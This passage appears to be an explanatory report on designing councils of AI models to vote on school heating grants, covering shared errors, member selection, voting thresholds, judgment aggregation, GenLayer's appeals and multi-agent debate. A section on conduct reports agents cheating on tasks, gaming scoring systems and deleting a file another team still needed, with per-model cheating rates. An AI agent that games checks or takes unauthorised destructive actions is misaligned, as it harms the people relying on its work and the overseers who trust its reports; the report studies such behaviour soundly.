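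| *SynthAVE*, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.6 votes | 2.1 votes |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.0 votes | 2.5 votes |

In every row, choosing a model from a different developer adds between a tenth and half of a vote. *SynthAVE* has the largest gap, probably in part because some judges within a family differ mainly in their prompts. It is also a useful contrast to Kohli, because its panel outperformed every individual judge despite being worth only about 2.6 effective votes.

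The pattern is similar for numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Adding a second model therefore helps much more than asking the first one again, but choosing the second model from another family brought no detectable further benefit.

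Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation can achieve so little. Rearranging the definition of phi, for two members with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives:

Probability that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + phi × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Choosing a member from a different model family changes phi, but the first term depends only on accuracy. If both members are wrong 20% of the time, lowering phi from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping phi at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 17% reduces them to 8.0%. At these rates, a ministry gains nothing by giving up three points of accuracy to get a member from a different family.

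In the actual data the benefit was smaller still. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families, so mixing families did not help, partly because the families with only one model happened to have weak ones. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models the ministry picks matters far more than whether they come from the same company.

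Correlations between pairs of models also underestimate how often all the models fail at once. Chen collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), so no voting rule could have selected a correct answer to them. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on about 2% of problems.

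Multiple-choice tests make a large pool of models look more diverse than it is, because at least one model usually guesses right from four options. Chen gave models 79 science questions with and without answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none that every model got wrong with them. A grant decision has only two options, but the work behind it, such as calculating whether the heating can be finished in eighteen months, is open-ended, so tests of possible members should include that work.

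It is unclear whether the problem is getting worse. The 2025 studies found that better models were more alike, which suggests the problem should grow as models improve. But the correlations Chen found across families of mid-2026 models (0.38 and 0.46) are about the same as those Kohli found for older models, though the tasks were different. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found in a small exploratory check that OpenAI and Anthropic models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but only for the two smaller of the three Claude models tested. None of these measurements includes the strongest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

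### Large differences in conduct

Models differ much more in how they behave when nobody is checking. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if it satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or does something it shouldn't to get the job done. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using.

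According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Two models from one developer can therefore differ more in how often they cheat than models from rival companies do.

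These cheating rates show that leading models are not interchangeable, but this kind of difference doesn't make a vote more reliable. The rates don't show whether two models cheat in the same scenarios, and phi can't settle that either when the rates are this far apart. Even if the 0.8% model cheated only where the 62.8% model did, phi would be at most 0.07, which looks like near-independence. That low phi would be a poor reason to appoint the 62.8% model. For conduct like cheating, the ministry should exclude the bad candidates before it considers diversity.

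### Why models share mistakes

Nobody outside the companies can retrain a leading model with one ingredient changed, so the evidence about why models err together is circumstantial. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers the usual explanations (overlapping training text, similar post-training and the common transformer design) for correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Those figures probably overstate the similarity, because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any meaningful bias.

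Shared training text could plausibly cause models to err on the same questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that some errors follow from the statistics of pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When developers train on much the same web pages, the same facts will be rare in their training text, so their models should struggle with the same questions. This doesn't explain why the models would also give the same wrong answer.

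Models from different developers sometimes make the same mistakes. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, a subject on which the written record is very uneven. But an error shared by a few models doesn't necessarily reflect a gap in every developer's training data. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) tested models on peoples who live on both sides of a national border. Both of the main models failed three questions in both languages. When the researchers tested three more models, all five failed only one of those questions, which was about the Lahu people.

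Distillation is the best explanation for the most extreme pairs. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated link between the two models. Separately built models seem very unlikely to agree that often, though nobody has shown how these two are related. In a council, such a pair would vote as a bloc despite coming from different companies. Distillation can't explain all the agreement, however, since nearly every pair in the data agreed more often than chance would predict.

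Similar post-training may produce shared habits. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models that had undergone instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges got the same 51 items wrong. About half of these errors involved choosing "contradiction" too readily, although only 16.5% of all items had that label. This looks more like a shared tendency to read strictly than a missing fact. A grant council with this tendency might refuse every application with a slightly late date. Better instructions may not correct it. When Kohli reworded the question, phi stayed at 0.39, and when the judges reasoned step by step, it rose to 0.46.

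Models also learn common human mistakes from what people write. TruthfulQA is a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models both accepted 21.0% of its false claims in their written answers, compared with 13.3% over all five datasets. Yet phi on TruthfulQA was 0.24, about the same as elsewhere, probably because phi picks up uneven difficulty within a set of cases, and a set made up of misleading questions is difficult throughout. The ministry could miss a shared misconception in the same way if it looked only at phi on a narrow set of applications.

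The transformer architecture is the least likely cause of shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis of Mamba models, which use a different architecture, suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse. The other causes are hard to rank on this evidence and probably overlap, since distillation can pass both gaps and habits from one model to another.

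### What might make members less alike

If shared text and shared habits are to blame, a ministry could look for models built in a different country for a different public. This seems to work on political subjects. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, an error called political substitution appeared only in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Max, and never in Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. *CIBuzzBench* (2026), a test of Chinese internet slang, found differences in ordinary language as well. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly erred by choosing an English phrase with a similar use but a different meaning, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more prone to translate literally. These differences are encouraging, but models that make different kinds of mistakes can still fail on the same items.

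The language an operator uses can matter as much as the country a model comes from. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measured how often models described things in line with the Chinese state's position. By one of its two AI judges, Chinese models did so in 18.7% of cases when asked in Chinese and 7.1% when asked in English. For other models, the figures were 6.4% and 1.6%. Chinese models asked in English therefore took the state's position about as often as other models asked in Chinese.

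Models from both regions share other biases. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that when sources in different languages contradict each other, models from both regions tend to distrust the Russian source, and the eastern models show the stronger bias. It is unknown whether a Chinese member would make different mistakes about heating budgets, so the ministry would have to test one.

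Specialist tuning is largely untested as a way to make members differ, and Kohli lists it among the open questions. A model tuned on construction costs might well notice what general models miss. But tuning every member on the ministry's past decisions would teach them all the same old mistakes. Tuning one or two members, each on different material, seems safer.

If all the members read the same misleading file, they may make the same mistake whichever models are chosen. Giving them separate evidence can reduce this risk. The ministry could give one member an independent cost estimate and another the building's entry in the land register, and ask all of them the same question. The argument for this is strong whenever the file is the likely source of error, though nobody seems to have measured how much it lowers the correlation for AI models. But it makes the votes harder to compare, since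 a lone dissenter may have seen something the others didn't.

A human is probably the member who would differ most from the models. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same items, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people, partly because the human majority defined the correct answers. Kohli also simulated the panels by drawing labels at random from the hundred given for each item, which removes any tendency of particular people to answer alike.

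Giving a human official a fifth vote alongside four models does little, even if the official's errors are quite unlike the models'. The official's vote decides the outcome only when the models split two against two. The reason for including a human is to catch errors that all the models make together, but in those cases the models outvote the official four to one. A human is more useful for checking a sample of the models' unanimous decisions than for voting.

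### Picking members by what they add

Most of these changes have uncertain effects, so the ministry should gather a pool of plausible candidates and choose among them by testing them on its own past applications. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that appointing the most accurate candidates is best if members err independently, and offers another method for when they don't.

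Their procedure needs a set of cases with known answers and every candidate's vote on each. It starts with the most accurate model. For each remaining candidate, it then calculates how much that model's votes would reduce uncertainty about the right answer once the current members' votes are known, a quantity called conditional mutual information. The candidate with the highest value joins, and the procedure repeats the calculation for the next seat. A near-copy of an existing member scores close to zero however accurate it is, because its votes add almost no new information. A weak model also scores low, because its votes give little information about the right answer.

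Turkmen and colleagues tried this with twelve models on medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form. The first two picks were GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate) and GPT-4.1 (82.2%), both from OpenAI. The next three were Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 77.4% down to 72.9%). Picking by accuracy alone would have given the first four seats to OpenAI models. A third method, which penalized any resemblance between votes, favored difference too heavily and gave the second seat to a model with 66.0% accuracy.

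The gain was real but small. Five members chosen by the new procedure were wrong 16.3% of the time, against 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so the five most accurate models together were no better than the first of them. Turkmen and colleagues also derive a floor that no number of members can break through:

Lowest possible error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) / √ρ)

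Here *q* is each member's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between members' underlying tendencies to fail. This correlation is usually larger than phi, and it averaged 0.55 among the twelve models. At that average, even an infinitely large council whose members are each wrong 20% of the time would be wrong 12.8% of the time.

Turkmen and colleagues' method doesn't suit a ministry that wants a simple majority vote, because it doesn't count votes. It uses a table that lists, for each possible pattern of votes, which answer was right more often in past cases. Unlike a majority vote, the table can make use of a member whose mistakes are predictable. It also needs a lot of data, since five members produce 32 possible patterns and twelve produce 4,096.

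A more direct test for a majority vote is how often each candidate is right when the existing members disagree. Suppose A and B already have seats, and the ministry is choosing a third member from candidates C and D. The third vote matters only when A and B disagree. On 100 past applications, A was right on 88 and B on 86. They were both right on 80, both wrong on 6, and split on the other 14. C was right on 87 of the 100 applications but only 7 of the 14 splits. D was right on only 84 applications but 11 of the splits. The council would therefore have been right on 91 applications with D and 87 with C, one fewer than A alone.

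The ministry can test every possible council of five. Twelve candidates form 792 such councils, and a computer can quickly calculate each one's majority error rate from the recorded votes. The council with the lowest rate will look better than it is, because some councils will have done well on those particular applications by luck. The ministry should therefore choose a council using half of the cases and trust only its error rate on the other half.

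Kohli's estimate of the effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items, but the judges in that study were wrong on about a third of them. A member that errs 5% of the time would make only about 15 mistakes in 300 applications, too few to tell whether its mistakes overlap with another member's. To measure that overlap, the ministry would need either more cases or a sample that deliberately includes extra difficult ones.

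When there are few questions with known answers to test models on, comparing how the models write can help narrow the pool. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models by 20 providers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compress together into one file. An unusually small joint file means the answers share a lot of structure. The researchers corrected for length and choice of characters by repeating the comparison with each answer's contents shuffled. Pairs that were further apart on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Differences in what the answers meant did not help predict shared errors once the researchers controlled for this measure.

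Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible councils of five. The 200 most varied ones gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable councils. Correct answers rose by less, from 71.6 to 72.4, because some wrong majorities turned into no majority. Five members voting to grant or refuse always produce a majority, so a grant council might benefit less.

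Gorbett and colleagues' method finds shared errors directly, without an answer key. The operator asks each member about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for instance whether the building is eligible and whether it is ineligible. A member that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and two members that do this on the same application share an error. The check can rule out a pair of candidates, but a pair that passes may still share many errors, because the check misses cases where both members consistently give the wrong answer. Those cases can be the majority. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, while the check could prove only 2% to 11% false.

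These results apply only to the versions tested. When a developer replaces a model, the new version may fail on different applications from the old one, so the ministry has to measure the overlap again before it lets the new version vote.

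## Choosing the rule that turns votes into a decision

Once the ministry has chosen the council's members, it has to decide how many of them must approve a grant. The same five votes can lead to a grant under one rule and a refusal under another. The rule also affects whether the council makes more wrong approvals or more wrong refusals.

### How many approvals to require

Suppose three members judge every application independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the school deserves the money. A majority approves an undeserving application if at least two members err, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of such cases. If the ministry requires unanimity, all three have to err, and the figure drops to 0.1%. But a deserving school then loses its grant if even one member errs, which happens in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of cases.

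Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto. The ministry could instead give a veto to one named member, perhaps the one best at the fund's legal rules, by requiring a majority that includes that member. It could also require only one approval.

The table compares these rules. The last two columns assume that the three members share some mistakes. All three err on the same 4% of applications, and each errs independently on 6.25% of the rest. Each member is still wrong 10% of the time, and the correlation between two members' errors (phi) is about 0.38, close to what Kohli measured.

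| Needed for approval | Wrongly approves (independent) | Wrongly rejects (independent) | Wrongly approves (shared mistakes) | Wrongly rejects (shared mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 27.1% | 0.1% | 20.9% | 4.0% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Majority including a named member | 1.9% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| All three members | 0.1% | 27.1% | 4.0% | 20.9% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to approve a grant rejects many deserving schools, even when council members make mistakes independently. If 900 of 1,000 applicants deserve a grant, unanimity rejects about 219 more deserving schools than a majority vote does and stops about three more bad grants. The trade-off is much worse when members share mistakes, because unanimity still rejects a fifth of the deserving schools but lowers wrongful approvals only from 5.1% to 4.0%.

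A supermajority is often a better compromise. With five independent members of the same accuracy, requiring four approvals gives a wrongful approval rate of 0.05% and a wrongful rejection rate of 8.1%. Requiring all five almost eliminates wrongful approvals but raises the wrongful rejection rate to 41%.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If half of all applications deserve a grant, a 2–1 approval by the three independent members is right nine times out of ten. The ministry should act on it unless a wrongful approval does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The odds that a 3–0 approval is right are 729 to 1, so it justifies acting even when a wrongful approval would do much more harm than that.

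Human institutions already vary their thresholds in this way. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) notes that criminal trials often require a supermajority to avoid convicting innocent people, while less than a majority sometimes suffices to decide that a complaint will be considered. For a council, a simple majority suits routine grants that the ministry can recover, and a single vote could be enough to open a fraud check. Unanimity or a high supermajority suits irreversible acts, such as demolishing a building. The ministry also has to word the question carefully, because a high threshold favors the default outcome. If the question is whether to stop a payment, a unanimity rule lets the payment continue unless every member votes to stop it.

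A veto can also send a proposal back for revision. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) tested teams of AI agents, organized like historical governments, on practical tasks. One team, based on Tang dynasty China, had a reviewer that could return plans to the planner. Another, based on Athens, had seven voters and majority rule. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the Tang team completed 88.2% of tasks, the Athenian team 68.4%, and a single agent 31.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the order reversed: the single agent completed 63.8%, the Athenian team 57.9%, and the Tang team 27.2%. One model played every role in a team, so this is weak evidence about councils of different models. The paper also describes teams that used up all their steps on repeated rejections, so a council that can return applications would need a limit on how often it does so.

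### Choosing among several options

A yes-or-no vote is less useful if the fund has money for only one of four projects. Suppose two of five members rank a library first, while the other three each rank a different school first and the library last. If each member votes only for its first choice, the library wins with two votes, even though a majority ranked it last.

Ranked ballots can avoid this. If both of the library's supporters rank the village school second, the school beats each of the other three projects in a head-to-head comparison. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. There isn't always one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. List reports that this happens in about 8.8% of cases for large groups choosing among three options, if every combination of rankings is equally likely. The ministry therefore needs a second rule for these cases.

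*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 52 designs for groups of language-model agents. In 68% of them, one agent decided or the option with the most first choices won, and none used a method that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists. The paper also reports that such methods were more accurate and coped better with corrupted agents, though only in tests where no agent voted strategically. Ruan and Zhang's own system uses this kind of voting, so they aren't neutral.

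If the council has to set an amount of money, it can take the median of the members' figures, because a single figure that is absurd or meant to skew the result can't move the median far.

### Weighting the votes

Equal votes waste information if the ministry knows that some members are better than others. For independent members that are equally accurate on deserving and undeserving applications, the best weight for a member with accuracy *p* is its log-odds:

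Weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A member that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one at 80% gets 1.39, one at 70% gets 0.85, and one at 50% gets 0. The council adds up the weights on each side and chooses the heavier side. If deserving applications are much more or less common than undeserving ones, it should also add the log-odds that a typical application is deserving. In a council with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70%, 70% and 70%, the two best members outweigh the other three by 3.58 to 2.54. When the council splits that way, the two best are right about 74% of the time.

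Many members wrongly refuse more often than they wrongly approve, so their approvals should carry more weight than their refusals. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the general formula. For example, if a strict member approves 60% of deserving applications and only 1% of undeserving ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an application is deserving by 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. Its refusal divides those odds by only 0.99 / 0.40, or about 2.5.

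### Why shared mistakes mislead the weights

Adding these weights treats every agreeing member as independent evidence, which is wrong if members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three members are near-copies of one model that is right 85% of the time, and two unrelated members are each right 90% of the time. If the copies vote against the other two, the copies win by 5.20 to 4.39. But the copies together provide only one vote's worth of evidence, so the two unrelated members should win by 4.39 to 1.73.

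Balasubramanian and colleagues correct for this with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. In the version for votes, each member has its own tendency to approve, and each pair has a coupling, a number that is positive if the two tend to approve together more than the right answer alone would explain. For a given right answer *y*, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to:

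exp(Σ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ)

Here *J*ⱼ is 1 if member *j* approves and 0 if it refuses, *h*ⱼ is its tendency to approve, and *W*ⱼₖ is the coupling between members *j* and *k*. The second sum runs over all pairs. The council compares this probability for *y* = approve and *y* = refuse. If the couplings are the same in both cases, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with corrected weights. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs approved together.

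Ignoring the couplings can reverse a verdict. In one of the paper's examples with three judges, a calculation that assumes independence puts the probability of "yes" at 96.8%, when the correct figure is 3.8%. The example is artificial, since two of its three judges are usually wrong. But the researchers prove that the problem can persist when every judge is right more often than not, however many judges there are. In their construction, nearly all the judges vote together when the right answer is yes, usually for yes but sometimes for no. When the right answer is no, they lean towards no by a smaller margin. A near-unanimous vote for "no" is therefore a sign that the right answer is yes. Even if the statistics supported it, a ministry could hardly defend paying a grant because nearly every member had opposed it.

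The researchers tested the method on ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was correct. The table shows how often each rule was right.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weights that assume independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
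| Ising model, same couplings for yes and no | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, different couplings for yes and no | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Correcting for shared mistakes gained between 6 and 10 percentage points over ordinary weights. This is much more encouraging than Kohli's finding that better aggregation recovers little of the accuracy lost to correlation. The tasks differ, and so does the amount of accuracy that could be recovered. On the summaries, about half of which were correct, equal votes did little better than a coin toss, and weights that still assumed independence gained 17.6 points. Some judges were probably leaning strongly towards one answer, which is easy to correct. No weighting can help when all the members make the same mistake and their votes look like any other unanimous vote. The main comparison also leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show that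 the corrected council would have beaten it.

The method needs no answer key, because an algorithm alternately guesses the right answers and adjusts the numbers to fit the guesses. But it needs many cases. The results in the table used 1,000 to 3,000 votes from each judge. For a council of five, the most flexible version has 31 numbers to estimate, and the ministry would have to re-estimate them whenever it replaced a member. A ministry with a few hundred past decisions would do better to remove near-copies and give the remaining members equal votes.

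### When the council contradicts itself

Every rule so far takes a single vote on the outcome. A public body usually has to give reasons too, and majority votes on the reasons can contradict the majority vote on the outcome. Suppose the ministry may fund a project only if it is both lawful and affordable:

| | Lawful? | Affordable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
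| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A council can find a project lawful and affordable yet refuse to fund it, even when each member is consistent. List (2008), in *Judgment aggregation*, traces this problem to Kornhauser and Sager, who described it as a problem for courts in 1986 and later called it the doctrinal paradox. Philip Pettit extended it to other groups under the name discursive dilemma. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, points out that it can't arise with a single judge, which casts doubt on the belief that a court with several judges is wiser. A ministry that replaces a single model with a council therefore introduces this problem.

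A cleverer voting rule won't remove this problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a theorem they had proved two years earlier. If a procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives every member equal weight and decides every question by the same method, it can't always reach complete and consistent conclusions when the questions are logically connected in this way.

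The ministry therefore has to decide which votes count. Under conclusion-based voting, the members vote only on whether to fund the project, and the council in the table refuses. Under premise-based voting, they vote separately on whether the project is lawful and whether it is affordable, and those two results determine the outcome, so the council approves.

Premise-based voting is often more accurate when each condition is easy to judge by itself. The heating grant has three conditions: an eligible building, a plausible budget and completion within eighteen months. If three independent members each judge every condition correctly 90% of the time, each member gets all three right only 72.9% of the time. A school that meets all the conditions is then approved 91.8% of the time under premise-based voting and 81.9% under conclusion-based voting. But premise-based voting also wrongly approves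 a school that fails one condition slightly more often, 2.6% of the time against 1.9%.

The gap becomes extreme when members are less accurate. In List's example, each member judges each of two conditions correctly 65% of the time, and so recognizes a candidate who meets both only 42% of the time. As the group grows, voting on the conclusion leads it to reject almost every qualified candidate, while voting on each condition makes it more likely to reach the right answer.

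Conclusion-based voting does better when members can tell that something is wrong but not what. List gives the example of experts checking a space shuttle. Most of them may correctly suspect a fault, but if each blames a different component, a majority will clear every component and premise-based voting will declare the shuttle safe. The same could happen in the school example. If one member doubts only the eligibility, another only the budget and the third only the deadline, each condition passes 2–1 and the council pays €80,000 on an application that every member wanted to refuse.

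Conclusion-based voting also makes it harder for a council to explain its decisions and act consistently. In the table's example, the ministry couldn't tell the applicant why it refused, because a majority rejected each possible reason. If another project later depends on whether the first was lawful, the council has no settled answer. Premise-based voting provides reasons and precedents, but it sometimes commits the council to decisions most members oppose. It also gives a member that favors refusal an incentive to vote against a condition it judges to be met.

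Premise-based voting seems the better default for the grant fund, since the ministry has to explain refusals and its conditions are fairly separate. The ministry should still ask every member for an overall verdict, and send the application to an official if the vote on that verdict conflicts with the premise-based result. The software should also check each member's answers for consistency, because a language model may call a project lawful and affordable and then vote against it.

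### Chair models and peer ranking

A chair model avoids contradictions by reading all the members' answers and writing one decision. List notes that a dictator can satisfy every requirement of the theorem except equal weight. A chair with the final word is in this position even if it follows the majority most of the time, because it decides when to do so.

Letting a chair overrule the majority can easily lower accuracy. In the opening example, the majority of three independent members was right 97.2% of the time, so a chair could help in only 2.8% of cases and could do harm in the rest. To do more good than harm, it would have to overturn wrong majorities at about 35 times the rate at which it overturns right ones. If majorities were wrong 10% of the time, it would still have to do so at nine times the rate. The chair is also a single target, because anyone who controls what it writes controls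 the decision, however many members voted.

It is safer to have ordinary software count the votes and the chair only draft the explanation. A second check can compare the draft with the recorded result. A chair is harder to avoid when the council has to produce a long text, since there may be no two identical answers to count. In that case, the members can vote on whether to accept the chair's draft.

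In Karpathy's LLM Council, the members also rank each other's answers. Such rankings suffer if models prefer their own output or output that resembles it. Goel and colleagues found the second tendency in judges, even after controlling for accuracy. Suppose members P and Q are closely related, R and S are unrelated to anyone, and R's answer is the best, followed by those of P, Q and S. Every member puts its own answer first, and P and Q put each other's second:

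| Ranking by | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | Q | R | S |
| Q | Q | P | R | S |
| R | R | P | Q | S |
| S | S | R | P | Q |

If first place earns three points, second two and third one, P beats R by 8 points to 7, although R's answer is better. P still wins, by 5 to 4, if each member ranks only the other three answers, with two points for first place and one for second, because Q still favours P. Hiding the names may not help either, since a model can favour a familiar style without knowing who wrote the text. The ministry could discard rankings between related members, or have models outside the council do the ranking.

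### Abstentions, ties and escalation

A member may fail to vote because its provider is down, because its safety training makes it decline, or because the file doesn't contain enough information. The ministry should record these reasons separately, since missing information, unlike an outage, may be highly relevant to judging the application.

The rule must also cover missing votes. If two of the five members abstain and the others split 2–1 for the grant, a majority of votes cast approves it, but a rule requiring three approvals refuses it. The first rule lets two members spend the money, while the second treats every abstention as a refusal, so an outage at two companies could block many deserving schools. A reasonable compromise is to count only votes cast, but require at least four and run the case again later if there are fewer.

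Four votes can end in a tie. If the members are equally accurate and independent, a 2–2 vote leaves the odds where they were before anyone voted. So if 80% of applications deserve a grant, approving tied ones would be right 80% of the time. Giving one member a casting vote is sensible only if that member is more accurate than the others. For a large grant, a tie is a good reason to ask a human.

Escalating every split vote works well when members make mistakes independently. The three members in the opening example, each right 90% of the time, would send 27% of cases to an official, and only about one in 700 of their unanimous decisions would be wrong. If members share mistakes, as in the second version of that example, the official would see 17% of cases but only about a fifth of the wrong majority decisions, because the other wrong decisions would be unanimous. The ministry should therefore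 also escalate decisions on large grants, even when the vote is unanimous, and have the official check a random sample of the other unanimous decisions.

### GenLayer's procedure

On GenLayer, the blockchain whose validators run language models, a randomly chosen leader proposes each result and the other validators vote on it, according to GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles*. Validators can word the same answer differently, so the developer of a contract chooses how to test for agreement: by requiring identical outputs, having a language model compare them, or using a custom check. GenLayer also has a detailed procedure for disputed votes.

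GenLayer always uses an odd number of validators to avoid ties. If a vote still fails to produce a consensus, the system may mark the transaction "undetermined" or appoint a new leader.

Anyone can appeal an accepted result before it becomes final. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the appellant pays a deposit and may lose it if the appeal fails. New validators join the original ones and first decide whether to reconsider the case. If they do, a new leader works out a result and the whole group reviews it. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Another GenLayer page describes each appeal panel as a fresh set, so it is unclear whether the original validators vote again. GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*, from January 2026, gives a range of 5 to 1,000 validators.

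This is a sensible way to save money, since easy cases need only five votes. An appeal to a much larger panel will almost certainly correct a mistake that only 5% of possible validators would make, but it will almost certainly repeat one that 80% of them would make.

jmlago (2025), in *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, a post from the GenLayer project, accepts part of this point. It explains that larger panels converge on the majority view of the validators, which may not be the truth. But it also argues that validators running the same model cast statistically independent votes if each uses its own random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. This is true only for a given case. Across cases, the validators still fail together on whatever their shared model finds difficult, which is the kind of dependence Eckhardt and Lee described.

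GenLayer's payments may make this worse. Validators are rewarded for voting with the majority and penalized for voting against it. jmlago argues that when votes are secret, validators have no better way to predict the majority than to look for the truth. But a validator could also predict it by running the most popular model, and one that is alone in spotting a shared mistake loses money for reporting it. GenLayer acknowledges that it needs variety and has suggested rewarding the least-used models. A ministry can avoid the problem by judging council members against cases with known answers instead of against each other.

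## Whether members should discuss before they vote

Under the voting rules described so far, no member sees another's answer before it votes. Human committees usually talk first, and AI models might benefit from doing the same. If four members would approve the school's application but the fifth has noticed that the contractor's quote expired, a discussion could alert the other four before they outvote it. But discussion also lets a member spread a bad argument, and it makes the members' mistakes less independent, which makes the vote that follows less reliable.

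### The debate procedure

Researchers call the usual procedure multi-agent debate, although the models don't have to take opposing sides. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that many later studies follow. Each model first answers alone. The software then pastes the other models' answers and reasoning into each model's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. It can repeat this exchange for several rounds. In most later studies, a majority vote on the last answers decides the result.

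Discussion among three copies of ChatGPT raised accuracy on arithmetic problems to 81.8%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. On school mathematics the figures were 85.0% and 81.0%, a gap too small to mean much on 100 problems. Sometimes all the copies started with wrong answers and still reached the right one, which no voting rule could have achieved. In other cases they agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

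### Good and bad persuasion

In the earlier example of three independent members who are each right 80% of the time, a plain vote makes about 104 errors in 1,000 applications. In 96 of these, two members are wrong and one is right, and in the other 8 all three are wrong. In another 384 applications, one member is wrong but the other two outvote it.

Discussion corrects an error if the only member that is right changes the vote of one of the other two. If this happens in 40% of the 96 cases where only one member is right, the council gains about 38 correct decisions. But there are four times as many cases, 384, where only one member is wrong. If that member changes another's vote in only 10% of them, the council loses about 38 correct decisions, which cancels the gain.

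The balance is different when members share mistakes. In the earlier example with difficult and easy applications, a majority vote of three members of the same accuracy makes about 185 errors. In about 102 of these, all three members are wrong, so no one can bring the right answer to the discussion. One right member faces two wrong ones in about 83 cases, and one wrong member faces two right ones in about 128. Discussion therefore breaks even if a lone right member is only about one and a half times as likely to persuade the other two as a lone wrong member is, but it can correct fewer than half of the errors.

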